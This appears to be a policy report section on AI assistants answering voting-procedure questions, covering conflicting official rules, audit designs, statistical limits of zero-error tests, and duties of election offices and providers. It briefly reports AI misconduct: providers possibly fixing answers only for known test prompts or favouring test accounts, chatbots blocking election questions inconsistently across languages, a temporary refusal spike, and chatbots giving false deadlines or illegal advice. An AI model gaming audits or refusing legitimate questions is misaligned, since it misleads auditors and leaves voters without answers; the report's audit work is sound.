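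On September 14, after voting had begun in parts of the country, the Court rejected the restrictions for now (6abc's *SCOTUS rejects Trump mail ballot restrictions for now ahead of midterms* (2026)). The 7–2 decision left the existing rules in place (6abc's *Supreme Court decision keeps mail-in voting as Pennsylvania officials push voter registration* (2026)).

For about three weeks, a Pennsylvanian who asked whether they could vote by mail in November could have found a presidential order, news that the Supreme Court had let it go forward, and Governor Shapiro's assurance that nothing had changed. Shapiro was right about the procedure at the time, but he couldn't promise it would last. The most useful answer was that mail voting was still open, and that the voter should request a ballot early and check with the county again before returning it.

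An assistant that dwelt on the legal dispute might have discouraged people from voting by mail, even though the restrictions never took effect and they could safely use that method. In *Mail voting is down so far among Pennsylvania Democrats*, Walker (2026) reported in October that some Democrats were still worried about voting by mail, and that Democrats had requested fewer mail ballots than in 2022 or 2024, but those numbers don't show whether worry was the reason.

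### Who has authority over what

The Constitution gives state legislatures the power to set the times, places and manner of congressional elections, and Congress the power to override them. It gives the president no comparable power to write election rules. The president can direct federal agencies, whose decisions may affect mail voting, but an executive order can't by itself change a state's ballot deadline.

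| Question | Who normally decides | Who can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What day is the federal general election? | Congress | Congress |
| When must a mailed ballot arrive? | The state legislature | Congress, for federal elections; courts |
| How should counties apply the rule? | The state election office, within the law | The legislature; courts |
| Where does this person vote? | Usually the county, city or township | Courts; in some emergencies, state officials |
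| Does this ballot count? | The local election office | Courts |

Documents from one office can also differ in legal authority. Pennsylvania's state election office issues directives, which have the force of law when a statute authorises them, and guidance, which describes what the office considers best practice. An assistant that finds a directive from March and guidance from May shouldn't assume that the guidance takes precedence because it is newer.

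A state's highest court makes the final decision on questions of state law, and the U.S. Supreme Court does so on questions of federal law, so two cases about the same envelope could be open at once.

### A procedure for conflicts

An assistant that finds conflicting official information could take these steps:

1. Find out the voter's state, and their county if it matters, and identify the authority that decides the question there.
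2. Compare the dates on which the competing rules take effect, not just the dates on which somebody posted them.
3. Look for court orders newer than the instructions, and check whether a higher court has paused or reversed them.
4. If doubt remains, recommend the action that protects the vote under every plausible reading.
5. Tell the voter about the conflict in a sentence or two.
6. Name the local office to call, with a phone number from the state's directory and not from the disputed page.

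The first two steps are enough for Ohio's old calendar. The legislature sets the deadline, and its new rule took effect before the May primary. Someone asking in February would also get the right answer if the assistant compared the rule's effective date with the date of the election, not the date of the question. Arizona's temporary signature deadline is similar, but the assistant has to notice that a special law overrides the permanent one.

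Pennsylvania in early October 2022 is a harder case. The state office had the authority to instruct counties, its guidance was a few days old, and no newer court order contradicted it, so the first three steps would have led the assistant to conclude that counties would count an undated ballot. Only the fourth step would have protected the voter, because writing the correct date was safe however the courts later ruled.

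If two official sources give different deadlines, the voter should plan around the earlier one. If that date has passed but the later one might be right, the assistant shouldn't tell the voter that they are too late. The voter should call the election office and still try to vote.

Sometimes no action is safe under both readings. A voter with two possible polling places can't be in line at both, so the assistant should give the county's phone number and suggest calling before leaving home. Conflicts over eligibility are riskier because voting while ineligible can be a crime. If sources disagree on whether a person with a criminal conviction may vote, that person needs an answer from the election office or a lawyer before casting a ballot.

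The third step is the hardest to carry out during a chat. An assistant searching in September 2024 might have found the Pennsylvania decision that excused voters from dating their ballots but missed the one that voided it two weeks later. Someone who follows the case can carry out this step more reliably and attach a note to the record in an election data feed, so the assistant doesn't have to reconstruct the litigation for every voter.

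Mentioning a conflict also has a drawback, because people stop reading warnings that appear on every answer. De la Fuente and colleagues found the opposite fault in the models they tested, which often gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed. The researchers recommend expressing uncertainty in those cases. This seems right for the Pennsylvanian who has already mailed an undated ballot, since the court case affects whether that ballot will count. Someone who still has the envelope can date it, so half a sentence about the case is enough.

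### Election authorities that aren't independent

Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that AI companies should be planning for formerly trusted agencies, such as CISA or the Justice Department, to publish bad information, but he did not know what chatbots should do if that happened. In the United States, states run elections, so chatbots can check state election offices and courts, which don't answer to the president. In a country where the government controls both the election commission and the courts, an assistant may find no honest official source.

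There is a case for overriding such a commission. If it published false polling hours for opposition districts, an assistant that repeated them would help keep people from voting. A foreign provider may also be freer to contradict the government than local newspapers are.

An election commission can hurt the opposition while publishing only accurate information. Days before Venezuela's regional elections in October 2017, the electoral council moved more than 200 polling places, mostly in areas that favoured the opposition. Voters had good reason to distrust the council, but they could only vote at the new addresses. An assistant that rejected the council's list and gave people their old polling places would have made the damage worse.

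A provider would also have to decide which election commissions to distrust. Governments, including the provider's own, would lobby over those decisions, and a country could reasonably object to a foreign company overruling its election authority. If an assistant contradicted a commission, the commission might have it blocked just before the vote. Public distrust isn't a good enough basis for these decisions. In the United States, trust in federal agencies has swung with the party in power, so an assistant that followed public trust would change its sources whenever the presidency changed parties.

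On balance, a provider should normally give the commission's dates and addresses and name the commission as the source. It should depart from them only when they contradict the country's published election law, when they contradict the commission's own earlier notice without explanation, or when several independent observers report otherwise, for example that a polling place is closed. Even then, it should show both versions, since the provider could be wrong.

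This limited deference applies only to information about how to vote. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing the tallies from individual polling stations. An assistant should report that announcement as the council's claim and include the evidence against it.

The assistant may also need to change its advice to call an election office. In a country where people fear that the government tracks its opponents, a phone call about voting could expose the caller. The assistant could instead name an independent observer group or a voters' organisation, if one still operates there, and let the voter decide whom to contact.

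## How could outsiders verify that an assistant defers to official sources?

Outsiders can check whether an assistant defers to official sources by finding or creating cases where the official source disagrees with other information, then seeing which version the assistant gives. Ordinary accuracy tests can't show this, because an assistant can score well on them without giving official sources priority.

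Suppose an assistant correctly tells an Ohio voter that a mailed ballot must arrive by 7:30 p.m. on Election Day. It may have taken the deadline from the secretary of state's website, a news story, or its model's training data. Nobody can tell which from the answer alone, but the source will matter the next time Ohio changes its deadline.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that an assistant failed to defer to official sources, either. An assistant that repeated the old deadline from Hamilton County's calendar did follow an official source, but one that had been superseded. Auditors therefore need to know which sources the assistant could have found as well as what it answered.

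### Six tests

No single test covers all of this, but six together would come close.

| Test | Procedure | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dated ground truth | Establish the right answer from the responsible authority's rules and save a copy of each page | Share of answers that are right and complete on that date |
| Support for claims | Compare each claim with the official text the answer cites | Share of claims that the text supports |
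| Conflict | Supply an official page and an unofficial one that disagree | Share of answers that follow the official page |
| Change | Repeat a question before and after a real rule change | Time until 95% of answers give the new rule |
| Language | Ask matched questions in each language | Gap between languages on the other measures |
| Consumer app | Repeat each question in the app, from several accounts | Share of repeated answers that contradict each other |

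The first test, the most familiar, depends on consistent grading. In their June test, de la Fuente and colleagues had analysts independently review 300 answers a second time. They also compared another 300 side by side where the English and Spanish grades differed most, to check whether graders had been stricter in one language.

An audit of deference should also save a copy of each official page on the day of the test, since the office may later change it. Where authorities disagree, as they did over Pennsylvania's envelope dates, the answer key should include both rules and the action that satisfies both.

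### Does the cited page support the answer?

The best-known test of whether citations support AI answers is a study of Google's AI Overviews that The New York Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI company. According to *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), software ran Google searches for factual questions with known answers, took screenshots of the summaries and collected the passages they cited. One AI model judged whether each summary answered the question correctly, and another judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

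Of 1,609 summaries produced with Gemini 3, 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the sources. The summaries contained about three claims each, and the sources supported 67% of all claims. Longer answers have more chances to include an unsupported claim, so an audit should report both the share of supported claims and the share of fully supported answers.

An unsupported claim may still be true, because the software checked only the passages that Google linked to and the evidence might have been elsewhere on the page. Oumi sells tools for building this kind of checker. It checked the claim-judging model by hand on just 25 accurate summaries, too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

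The widely reported rise in unsupported answers, from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, comes from only 158 questions that Webb could compare across both versions. This suggests a real increase, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percentage points. The Decoder describes the 56% as a share of correct answers, but it is a share of all 158 answers. Among correct answers, the unsupported share would be about 60%. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes" and objected that people don't normally search for such questions.

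The same method would suit voting questions better than trivia, because auditors can define in advance which text should support the answer. They would need to count claims supported only by a newspaper separately from those supported by the state's website. But the test wouldn't catch omissions. An Ohio answer that leaves out the extra four days for soldiers overseas could still have perfect citations, so auditors also need the full answer key.

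### When the sources disagree

Conflict tests come closest to measuring deference itself. To run one, auditors need to control what the assistant finds, which is hard on the open web. Hagar (2026) did this in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* using TRACE, a test system that replaces live web search with a fixed set of results. Every model sees the same ten articles, so the search engine can't cause differences in which ones they cite.

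Hagar studied how an assistant's stored notes about a user affect its choice of sources. Six models answered five questions about the midterms, ten times each, under ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 runs. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three citations, while an unrelated note about a houseplant made no detectable difference. The results suggest that a user's history could affect whether an assistant picks the county's page or a favourite news site, although Hagar's questions weren't about voting procedure.

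Auditors could test this by giving each source a different ballot deadline. Suppose the model learned in training that ballots are due on November 3, but the official page says November 6 and a news story says November 9. An answer of November 6 shows that the model followed the official page, while November 3 points to memory and November 9 to the news story. In half of the runs, auditors should swap the dates on the two pages and change the order of the pages, so that a habit of choosing the later date or the first result isn't mistaken for deference.

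If 170 of 200 answers followed the official page, the deference rate would be 85%, with a margin of error of about five points. Auditors should keep the invented dates inside the closed test system, because a fake election page on the public web could mislead voters.

Peters and colleagues used a similar design in their test of party positions, and their grading method is worth copying. Three smaller models answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it expressed doubt, and a fixed formula turned the majority answers into a score. This meant that no model had to rate a response's overall quality.

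Some tests should include an official page that the assistant ought to reject, such as an expired county calendar or a notice from an office with no authority over the deadline. Otherwise, an assistant could pass by simply preferring any .gov address.

Closed tests are limited because they don't use the real product. Hagar acknowledges that TRACE doesn't reproduce commercial tools and that its findings may not carry over to them. Auditors should therefore also test with conflicts that already exist online, such as the one between Arizona's temporary deadline for fixing signatures and the deadline on many older pages. These tests show what the actual app does, but if it gives the old deadline, outsiders can't be sure its search returned the new one.

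### Timing a rule change

Asking an assistant about a rule that has just changed helps show whether it looked up the answer or recalled it from training. If Ohio changed its deadline on Monday and an assistant gave the new one on Tuesday, the assistant must have received new information, because training and releasing a model takes much longer than a day. It might still have got the date from a news story instead of the state.

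To measure how long an assistant takes to reflect a change in election law, auditors would start questioning it before the change and continue afterwards. They should record when the law, the official page and the assistant's answers each changed. Otherwise they could blame the provider for a county's delay in updating its website. The question should also name an election. In February 2026, "When is my ballot due for the May 5 primary?" had a clear answer, while a general question about Ohio's deadline could refer to either the rule in force or the one that would replace it.

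After a voting rule changes, auditors could ask the assistant about it 20 times a day and count the update as complete once at least 19 answers were right on several days in a row. One correct answer isn't enough, since the next person may still get the old rule. Daily questions can measure the delay in updating only to within about a day. That is fine for a new statute, but if a court keeps the polls open for an extra hour, auditors would have to ask every few minutes.

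Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) provide the best template for repeated testing in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They combined 573 questions with 22 variations of wording to make 12,606 prompts, and put these to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Fortune (2025) reports a total of 16 million responses.

Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should have stayed the same from questions whose answers could change with the news. The first group serves as a control. If an assistant's answers about Ohio's deadline change on the day the state posts a new rule on its website, and its answers about unchanged rules elsewhere stay the same, the new rule is the likely cause. If all the answers change at once, the company has probably changed the model or its safeguards.

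The models' behaviour changed during the campaign, sometimes gradually and sometimes suddenly, and not every change coincided with an announced update. The results of a single test in July could therefore have been out of date by October. Cen and colleagues published their data, so others can study these changes.

The study is more useful as a design to copy than as a source of current results. All the models it tested date from before July 2024. Some had no internet access, and others searched with third-party tools instead of the search built into the consumer products. Many of the questions were about candidates and likely election results, so a version for voting procedure would need its own questions about registration and ballots.

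### Other languages and the real app

Language tests need matched questions, and a bilingual election worker should check the translations. Auditors also need to find the cause of any gap between languages. Peters and colleagues kept the source text in its original language and asked for the answer in English, which isolates the effect of the output language. Auditors could similarly give a model the same English county page and request answers in English and Spanish. If the Spanish answers still leave out more exceptions, poor search results can't be the reason.

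Outsiders need to count refusals separately in each language. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 European and American elections and found major inconsistencies in when the chatbots blocked election questions. An assistant that refuses to answer in one language could give no wrong answers in that language and still be useless to voters who speak it.

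Most large studies query models through a developer interface (API), which is faster than typing into an app but lacks the app's instructions, filters and memory. The results may not hold for the app, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* concludes. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) cites earlier findings that ChatGPT's app and API select different sources.

Germany's 2024 state elections provided an extreme example of how API results can differ from what voters see. AlgorithmWatch found high error rates when it tested Gemini through the API. In a browser, Gemini blocked election questions very effectively, so few ordinary users would have seen those wrong answers. The API results overstated how often Gemini misinformed voters and missed how often it left them without an answer.

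Asking questions from real people's accounts is a more realistic method. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states installed a browser extension between October 31 and November 3. The extension sent each question four times from the user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

The repeated answers matter because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same response twice. The researchers measured how much answers with memory differed from answers without it, then subtracted the normal difference between two answers in the same setting. They found that memory slightly changed the political slant of answers about candidates and the news. They didn't test answers about voting procedure, but auditors could use the same comparison to see whether memory changes the deadline an assistant gives or the source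 it cites for it.

### What zero errors can prove

When a test finds no errors, the number of independent answers limits how much the result proves. If each answer has a true chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for any reasonably large sample. Zero errors in 100 answers are therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

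States United found no errors in its second round of 402 responses. But all 79 responses from one of its Google accounts were lists of links without any prose, so the researchers could have found errors in at most 323 responses. This gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on the error rate.

The real limit is higher, because many of the responses from States United's other Google sessions were also just links. Based on the published percentages, about 241 responses contained prose, 160 from ChatGPT and 81 from Google. Counting only those, the limit is about 1.2% for both products together, 1.9% for ChatGPT alone and 3.7% for Google alone. Some of those responses were about candidates or swing states, so there is even less evidence on voting procedure.

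Repeated questions weaken it further. If ChatGPT correctly explains how to register in Michigan, a second copy of the same question adds little new information. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

*m* is the number of answers to each question. *r* is how strongly errors on the same question are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all right or all wrong). Suppose the 241 answers came from 30 combinations of question and state, about eight answers each, and *r* was 0.5. The effective sample size would be about 54, and the upper limit would rise to 5.6%. Nobody can estimate *r* from a test that found no errors, so the adjustment has to rely on an assumption or on other studies.

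Even a small error rate produces many wrong answers when many people ask. The table shows the largest number of wrong answers consistent with States United's result if a million people each asked a similar question.

| Assumption about the 402 responses | Answers that count | Upper limit | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude only the 79 known lists of links | 323 | 0.9% | about 9,300 |
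| Count only the estimated prose answers | 241 | 1.2% | about 12,400 |
| Also adjust for repeats, with *r* assumed to be 0.5 | about 54 | 5.6% | about 56,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number could be zero. They apply only to questions like those States United asked. The share of wrong answers could be much higher for voters who have just moved or who live in a state with a new law. Each product also needs a large enough sample of its own, because products differ. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors across the seven products in the October test that Gardner commissioned.

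To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, auditors would need about 3,000 independent answers without a mistake. If they found one mistake, they would need about 4,700 answers. Asking many different questions once or twice is therefore better than asking about the same deadlines a few hundred times, unless auditors are testing consistency or update lag.

### Providers' own tests and public monitors

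Providers' own tests could be the most informative, because providers can see things that outsiders can't. Anthropic tested its models for the 2026 midterms with more than 200 questions, each worded three ways. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic concluded that people asking about the midterms are "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

Anthropic's test measured whether the model searched, not whether it found the right page or gave the right answer. A model that searched and then copied Ohio's old election calendar would have passed. The three examples Anthropic published are also about who is running, not how to vote. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, which made web search available, Sonnet 4.6 gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of English voting questions. That test used different questions, but it shows that a model able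 to search can still give many inaccurate or incomplete answers.

The search rates are still a useful warning, because if they held for a million questions, between 50,000 and 80,000 answers would rely on memory alone. Anthropic's update also reports that the two models responded "appropriately" to 100% and 99.8% of 600 other election prompts. Those prompts tested whether the models refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, so the figures are not accuracy rates.

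Anthropic could make the search test much more informative by publishing which pages the model opened and how often its answers matched the responsible office's rules. It has already released the method and data for its political bias test, so outsiders can repeat that test.

Several independent projects monitor assistants over time. The LLM Election Observatory collects AI answers about the midterms along with the sources they cite. Hagar built most of the fixed search results for TRACE from articles cited in answers the Observatory collected on two days in September. However, none of the five Observatory questions that Hagar used asks for a deadline or a polling place. The Algorithms+Elections Project also cites the Observatory as an example of an audit that doesn't account for how people use chatbots.

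Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* does test consumer products daily and reports collecting 274,931 responses, but it covers candidates and races rather than voting procedure. Together, these projects show that outsiders can question assistants every day for months. Adding voting procedure would mostly require different questions and someone to keep an answer key up to date.

### What outsiders can't see

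Even a perfect set of answers wouldn't show exactly how an assistant produced them. Webb had to assume that Google's model received the passages cited in its summary, but the model may have received other parts of those pages or sources that it didn't cite. If an assistant uses a data feed, an outsider can't tell whether a date in its answer came from a new query to the feed, a stored reply or the model's training data.

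*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that providers make many updates without announcing them, so even a model with the same name may behave differently a month later. A company could also be testing two versions of its product on different users, and an auditor with one account would see only one of them.

The purpose of an audit determines how much it matters whether a correct answer came from an official source. A voter just needs the right deadline, however the assistant found it. An election office deciding whether to rely on an assistant through the next rule change has more reason to care about the source, because an assistant that guessed right this year may not do so again. Outsiders can get good indirect evidence of deference by testing how an assistant answers when sources conflict or official information changes, but only the provider has the records needed to confirm how it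 produced an answer.

### Logs, signatures, archives and registers

Four kinds of records could fill parts of this gap.

| Record | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval log | Which pages or feed records the model received | Which of them determined the answer |
| Signed official data | Who issued a record, when, and whether anyone altered it | Whether the rule is right or the assistant used it |
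| Archived answers | How the product answered test questions on past dates | Answers to real voters |
| Public error register | Known mistakes and how long each took to fix | Mistakes that nobody reported |

A retrieval log would help most. For each test question, it should list the search terms, the pages found, the text passed to the model, any feed record and when it was issued, and the model version. If an assistant missed Arizona's temporary deadline, outsiders could check the log to see whether the right page was missing or the model received it but didn't use it. The election office and the provider would then know which of them had something to fix.

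Providers could give approved auditors logs of the questions they ask from test accounts, without opening real users' conversations. A provider might treat test accounts better than ordinary ones, so auditors should compare the answers from those accounts with a sample from volunteers' accounts.

A digital signature is a code that an election office computes from a record using a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record came from the office and that nobody has changed it since. An assistant could display the signed record's number and time of issue next to a deadline, so that a voter or journalist could look up the same record.

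A signature can be valid even if the date it covers is wrong or outdated. Hamilton County's outdated calendar would have passed the check if the county had signed it. Each record therefore needs an expiry date or a notice of the record that replaced it. Thousands of local offices would also have to protect their signing keys. Having states sign for them would be more practical, as would having an aggregator sign its own records, although an aggregator's signature wouldn't prove that the election office had approved them.

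Archiving an assistant's answers is the easiest check to start, because outsiders need no special access to the provider's systems. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers can't find out how a model would have answered last month if nobody asked it then. Their project, AI Watchman, repeats questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025 it measured a rise in GPT-5's refusals about abortion that disappeared a week later, and a yearly audit would almost certainly have missed that change.

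An error register would list each confirmed mistake with the question, the wrong answer, the official rule that contradicts it, and the dates the mistake was reported and fixed. For example, it would have shown that Grok gave false ballot deadlines for ten days. The register couldn't be used to calculate an error rate, and a company that encourages people to report mistakes could look worse than one that hides them. Comparing how quickly companies fix confirmed errors would be fairer.

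If only one of these records could be collected before the next election, archived answers would be the most realistic choice. Metaxa and Engler argue from the history of social media that researchers can't count on companies to share data, so a programme that depends on logs might never begin. But providers that want to show that their assistants defer to official sources should offer logs, since the other three records can't show which sources reached the model.

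### Privacy, cost and known questions

Tests from real accounts can expose private information, because an assistant with memory may mention a user's employer or health in an answer about voting. The Algorithms+Elections Project let participants read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing, and also ran software to remove sensitive details. Auditors who test answers about voting procedure should do the same, and they should avoid collecting home addresses by using the addresses of public buildings in questions about polling places.

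Totals across many conversations carry less risk. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics makes up about half a percent of Claude conversations in the United States and that its share rose by about 20% in states holding May primaries. Similar totals for voting questions could help auditors choose a realistic mix of topics, but they wouldn't show whether the answers were right.

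The cost of an audit depends more on grading the answers than on collecting them. Asking 15 questions in each of 50 states, in two languages, five times each, across six products would produce 45,000 answers. Even at 17.5 cents each, the price of GPT-5.5's answers in the June test, they would cost less than $8,000. If a person spent three minutes grading each answer, the grading would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

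Software can do most of the grading if people check a random sample and every answer it marks as a serious error. Collecting answers from apps is harder to automate. Google tries to block automated searches, and Oumi needed special browser software to get around this. De la Fuente and colleagues had to enter the questions for Meta AI by hand. A sensible compromise would be to run the large test through APIs a few times a year and a smaller one in the apps every week, with daily checks near an election.

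Sharing questions would also save money. A funding proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, would give local election monitors an open toolkit with libraries of prompts for testing AI. But providers can read the libraries too, and could correct their assistants' answers to those prompts without improving their other answers.

If a provider corrected its assistant's answer about Arizona's signature deadline only because the question was on a test, people in Arizona would still get the right date. But outsiders could no longer learn much from the test about the assistant's answers for the other 49 states.

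Auditors could publish their method and keep half of the questions secret until after the election, dividing them at random so that neither half is harder. If an assistant got 98% of 500 public questions right and 88% of 500 secret ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Auditors should replace the secret questions in every round, because a provider can record them as soon as someone types them into its product. Drawing new counties and voter circumstances at random would make this fairly easy, and a provider that wanted to prepare for every combination would have to get the underlying election data right.

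## Which tasks can election offices, AI providers and others be held to?

Election offices can reasonably be held responsible for publishing correct rules and announcing changes, and AI providers for choosing their assistants' sources, wording the answers and correcting mistakes. It is harder to say who should make official data readable by software, who should independently check the assistants and who should pay, because the people who know most about voting rules have little money for this work. American law requires AI providers to do almost none of these tasks.

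### Nine tasks

To do a task well, an organisation needs the right knowledge, control over the page or product, enough staff and money, and some reason to care about the result. For most of the tasks, no single organisation has all four.

| Task | Knowledge | Control | Capacity | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a rule | State and local election offices | The same offices | Good in most states, thin in small counties | Strong, since confused voters call the office |
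| Making it readable by software | Aggregators and web developers | Whoever runs the website or feed | Aggregators and providers | Weak for offices |
| Announcing changes | The office that applies the change | The same office | Enough for one notice, not for one per company | Strong near an election |
| Collecting local data | Local offices | Local offices | Aggregators, with help from states | Weak for very small elections |
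| Choosing sources | Officials know who decides what | Providers | Providers | Mixed, since careful searching costs money |
| Wording the answer | Officials know the exceptions | Providers | Providers | Mixed |
| Correcting errors | Officials know the rule, providers the product | Each controls its own pages or answers | Providers | Weak if only one voter saw the error |
| Auditing | Officials and researchers | Providers hold the logs | Universities, nonprofits and states, if funded | Providers gain from publishing good results |
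| Paying | Each group knows its own costs | Legislatures, companies and donors | Providers and governments | Weak for everyone |

Election offices can most clearly be held to publishing voter information, because nobody else can state a county's polling places with authority. Doing it well also takes little extra work. If Hamilton County, Ohio, had linked to the new ballot deadline from its old calendar, the calendar would have been much less likely to mislead voters.

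An election office can announce a change with little work if it has to tell only one organisation. If 10,000 local offices each had to notify six AI companies, a change affecting all of them would take 60,000 messages. If each office told its state, and the states posted the changes on a shared public list, the same change would take about 10,000.

Local data is harder to provide. A township clerk knows that voting has moved from the school to the fire station but may have no easy way to publish this in a form software can use. An aggregator could convert the information but has little reason to do so for a village of 900 people unless somebody pays.

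Providers control how answers are worded, but election officials could help. An election office could publish a plain summary of one or two sentences with each rule, including the main exception, for assistants to show unchanged. In Ohio, the summary would give the 7:30 p.m. deadline and mention the extra days for military and overseas voters.

Correction and auditing need the most outside pressure, because a provider loses little from a wrong answer that only one person saw. If that answer keeps the person's ballot from being counted, they may never find out why.

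### Could a small office monitor assistants?

De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that officials periodically ask AI tools voters' questions, log the errors and report them to developers. The best evidence on whether local offices could manage this is the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), which 834 officials answered in January and February.

Eighty percent of these officials said their budgets need to grow over the next five years to keep up with administration and security needs. More than one in five had requested money and not received it. Officials would be most likely to spend additional money on wages, poll workers and voting equipment. These priorities are sensible, and a county that can't staff its polling places shouldn't pay someone to test chatbots' answers instead.

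Few offices have much experience with AI. Only 16% of the officials use it in their work, up from 5% in 2024, and they mostly use it to draft social media posts and make graphics. Nearly half (46%) want guidance from government agencies on using it. The published results don't cover whether offices check assistants' answers, so they are indirect evidence about monitoring.

The Brennan Center invited 8,760 officials to take its survey, and fewer than one in ten replied. It weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, but the survey could still understate the shortage if the busiest offices didn't reply, or overstate it if officials with complaints were more likely to reply.

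Monitoring AI models' answers every week for the eight weeks before an election would take roughly 72 hours, when a small office has the least time to spare. This estimate assumes that each weekly check matches the June test by de la Fuente and colleagues, which used 15 questions per state, in two languages, with six models. That makes 180 answers, which would take one person nine hours to grade at three minutes each.

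Having all 10,000 local offices do this would also waste effort, because most voting rules are the same across a state. One round would take them 90,000 hours, while 50 state offices would cover most of the same questions in 450 hours.

A small office could manage a narrower check by asking four assistants for five local facts: the address of a polling place, its opening hours, the location of a drop box, the office's phone number and the date of the next local election. Grading the 20 answers would take about an hour. The office would do this once before each election and again if a polling place moves.

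The clerk would still need somewhere to report mistakes, and the state office seems the natural choice. Many counties already have contacts they could use, since 89% of officials in the Brennan Center's survey planned to coordinate with at least one other agency for the midterms.

### Where the proposals conflict

States United, de la Fuente and colleagues, and Democracy Works all want assistants to get their facts from election offices, but they would give those offices different amounts of work.

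States United recommends that election offices write in plain language, keep their web addresses consistent and add structured data markup, labels in a page's code that help software identify details such as deadlines. It also wants offices to get explanations of voting into the news, because news outlets supplied 15% of the links in the AI answers it studied. States United acknowledges it didn't test whether more coverage would improve those answers.

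De la Fuente and colleagues ask election offices to remove outdated pages and PDFs and to make their sites readable to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. Democracy Works would convert the offices' information for them, which would spare them much of the technical work.

The main dispute is over cost. If election offices have to adapt their websites to AI, taxpayers pay to improve private companies' products, and voters in poorer counties may get worse answers. But providers can't do some of this work, such as removing an expired calendar from a county's website.

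Election offices can fairly be held to work that would be worth doing even if AI assistants didn't exist. They should remove old deadlines and replace scanned images with text, because both changes help everyone who visits the site, including blind voters who use screen readers. Formatting data for AI products mainly benefits providers, so they should pay for it, either directly or through an aggregator. If this cost $500 per office, the total for all 10,000 offices would be $5 million. Several large companies could share that cost more easily than a township could pay $500.

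The proposals also differ on whether answers need links. States United wants every answer to link to the state's election website, and it calls these links the most important measure in its study. Democracy Works accepts products that answer from its data "without ever needing to send a voter elsewhere". A provider can easily include both an answer and a link. But if a regulator or auditor could set only one target, it should be the accuracy of the answer, because few people follow links.

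Of the three, only de la Fuente and colleagues ask lawmakers to act. They want mandatory risk assessments and incentives for companies to share data with independent evaluators. State laws on advanced AI, such as California's SB 53, focus on catastrophic risks like mass casualties, so companies' reporting on election information remains voluntary. A company can also end the partnerships that Democracy Works relies on or reverse the design choices that States United relies on.

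### Assistants run by election offices

An election office that runs its own assistant controls both the facts and the wording, and can learn which rules confuse voters. Arizona's BallotBot, for example, gives voters prepared options. Brazil's electoral court has answered common questions through a WhatsApp service since 2020.

But an assistant on an official website mostly serves people who have already found the official source. Someone who asks ChatGPT about Arizona's deadlines won't see BallotBot.

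An official chatbot could also reduce trust. In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box*, the elections researcher Lia Merivaki warns that voters who call or email an official and get a chatbot instead may be disappointed and then trust both the information and the official less. An office could limit this risk by offering the chatbot as an extra and continuing to answer the phone.

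If the assistant writes its own answers, the office takes on the same problem that AI companies have. In 2024, New York City's official chatbot for businesses told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips, which is illegal. The same year, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An American election office may have legal protections that an airline lacks, but voters would still blame it for its assistant's mistakes.

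A state is better placed than a county to run an assistant. Ioannis Ziogas, also at McCourt, recommends that offices disclose their use of AI, leave final authority with a person and let independent experts test the system. A state could pay for that testing once for all its counties. It would also need to decide how long to keep voters' conversations with the assistant, since public records laws might let other people request them.

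### What American law requires

Federal law places more duties on election offices than on AI companies. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires offices to post polling hours, voting instructions and other information at polling places in federal elections. To receive money under the act, states also had to include voter education in their plans. But Merivaki and Suttmann-Lea point out that the act provides no way to determine whether a state carried out the programmes it listed.

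Most states know little about how well their voter education works. Of the seven state offices that Merivaki and Suttmann-Lea interviewed, only Texas described a systematic way to measure this. It polls voters before and after the primary, partly to learn whether its advertisements improved their knowledge of identification rules.

No federal law specifically requires AI assistants to give accurate voting information. OpenAI supports two Senate bills, but neither would add that requirement. S. 1213 concerns deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and S. 2346 would have the U.S. Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices on AI.

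A misinformed voter could try to sue the AI provider for negligence. The provider might invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. The law would normally protect a search engine that links to a county page with wrong information. Courts have not settled whether it protects an answer written by a company's own model. The argument for protection is weaker if the model changed the meaning of its source or had no source.

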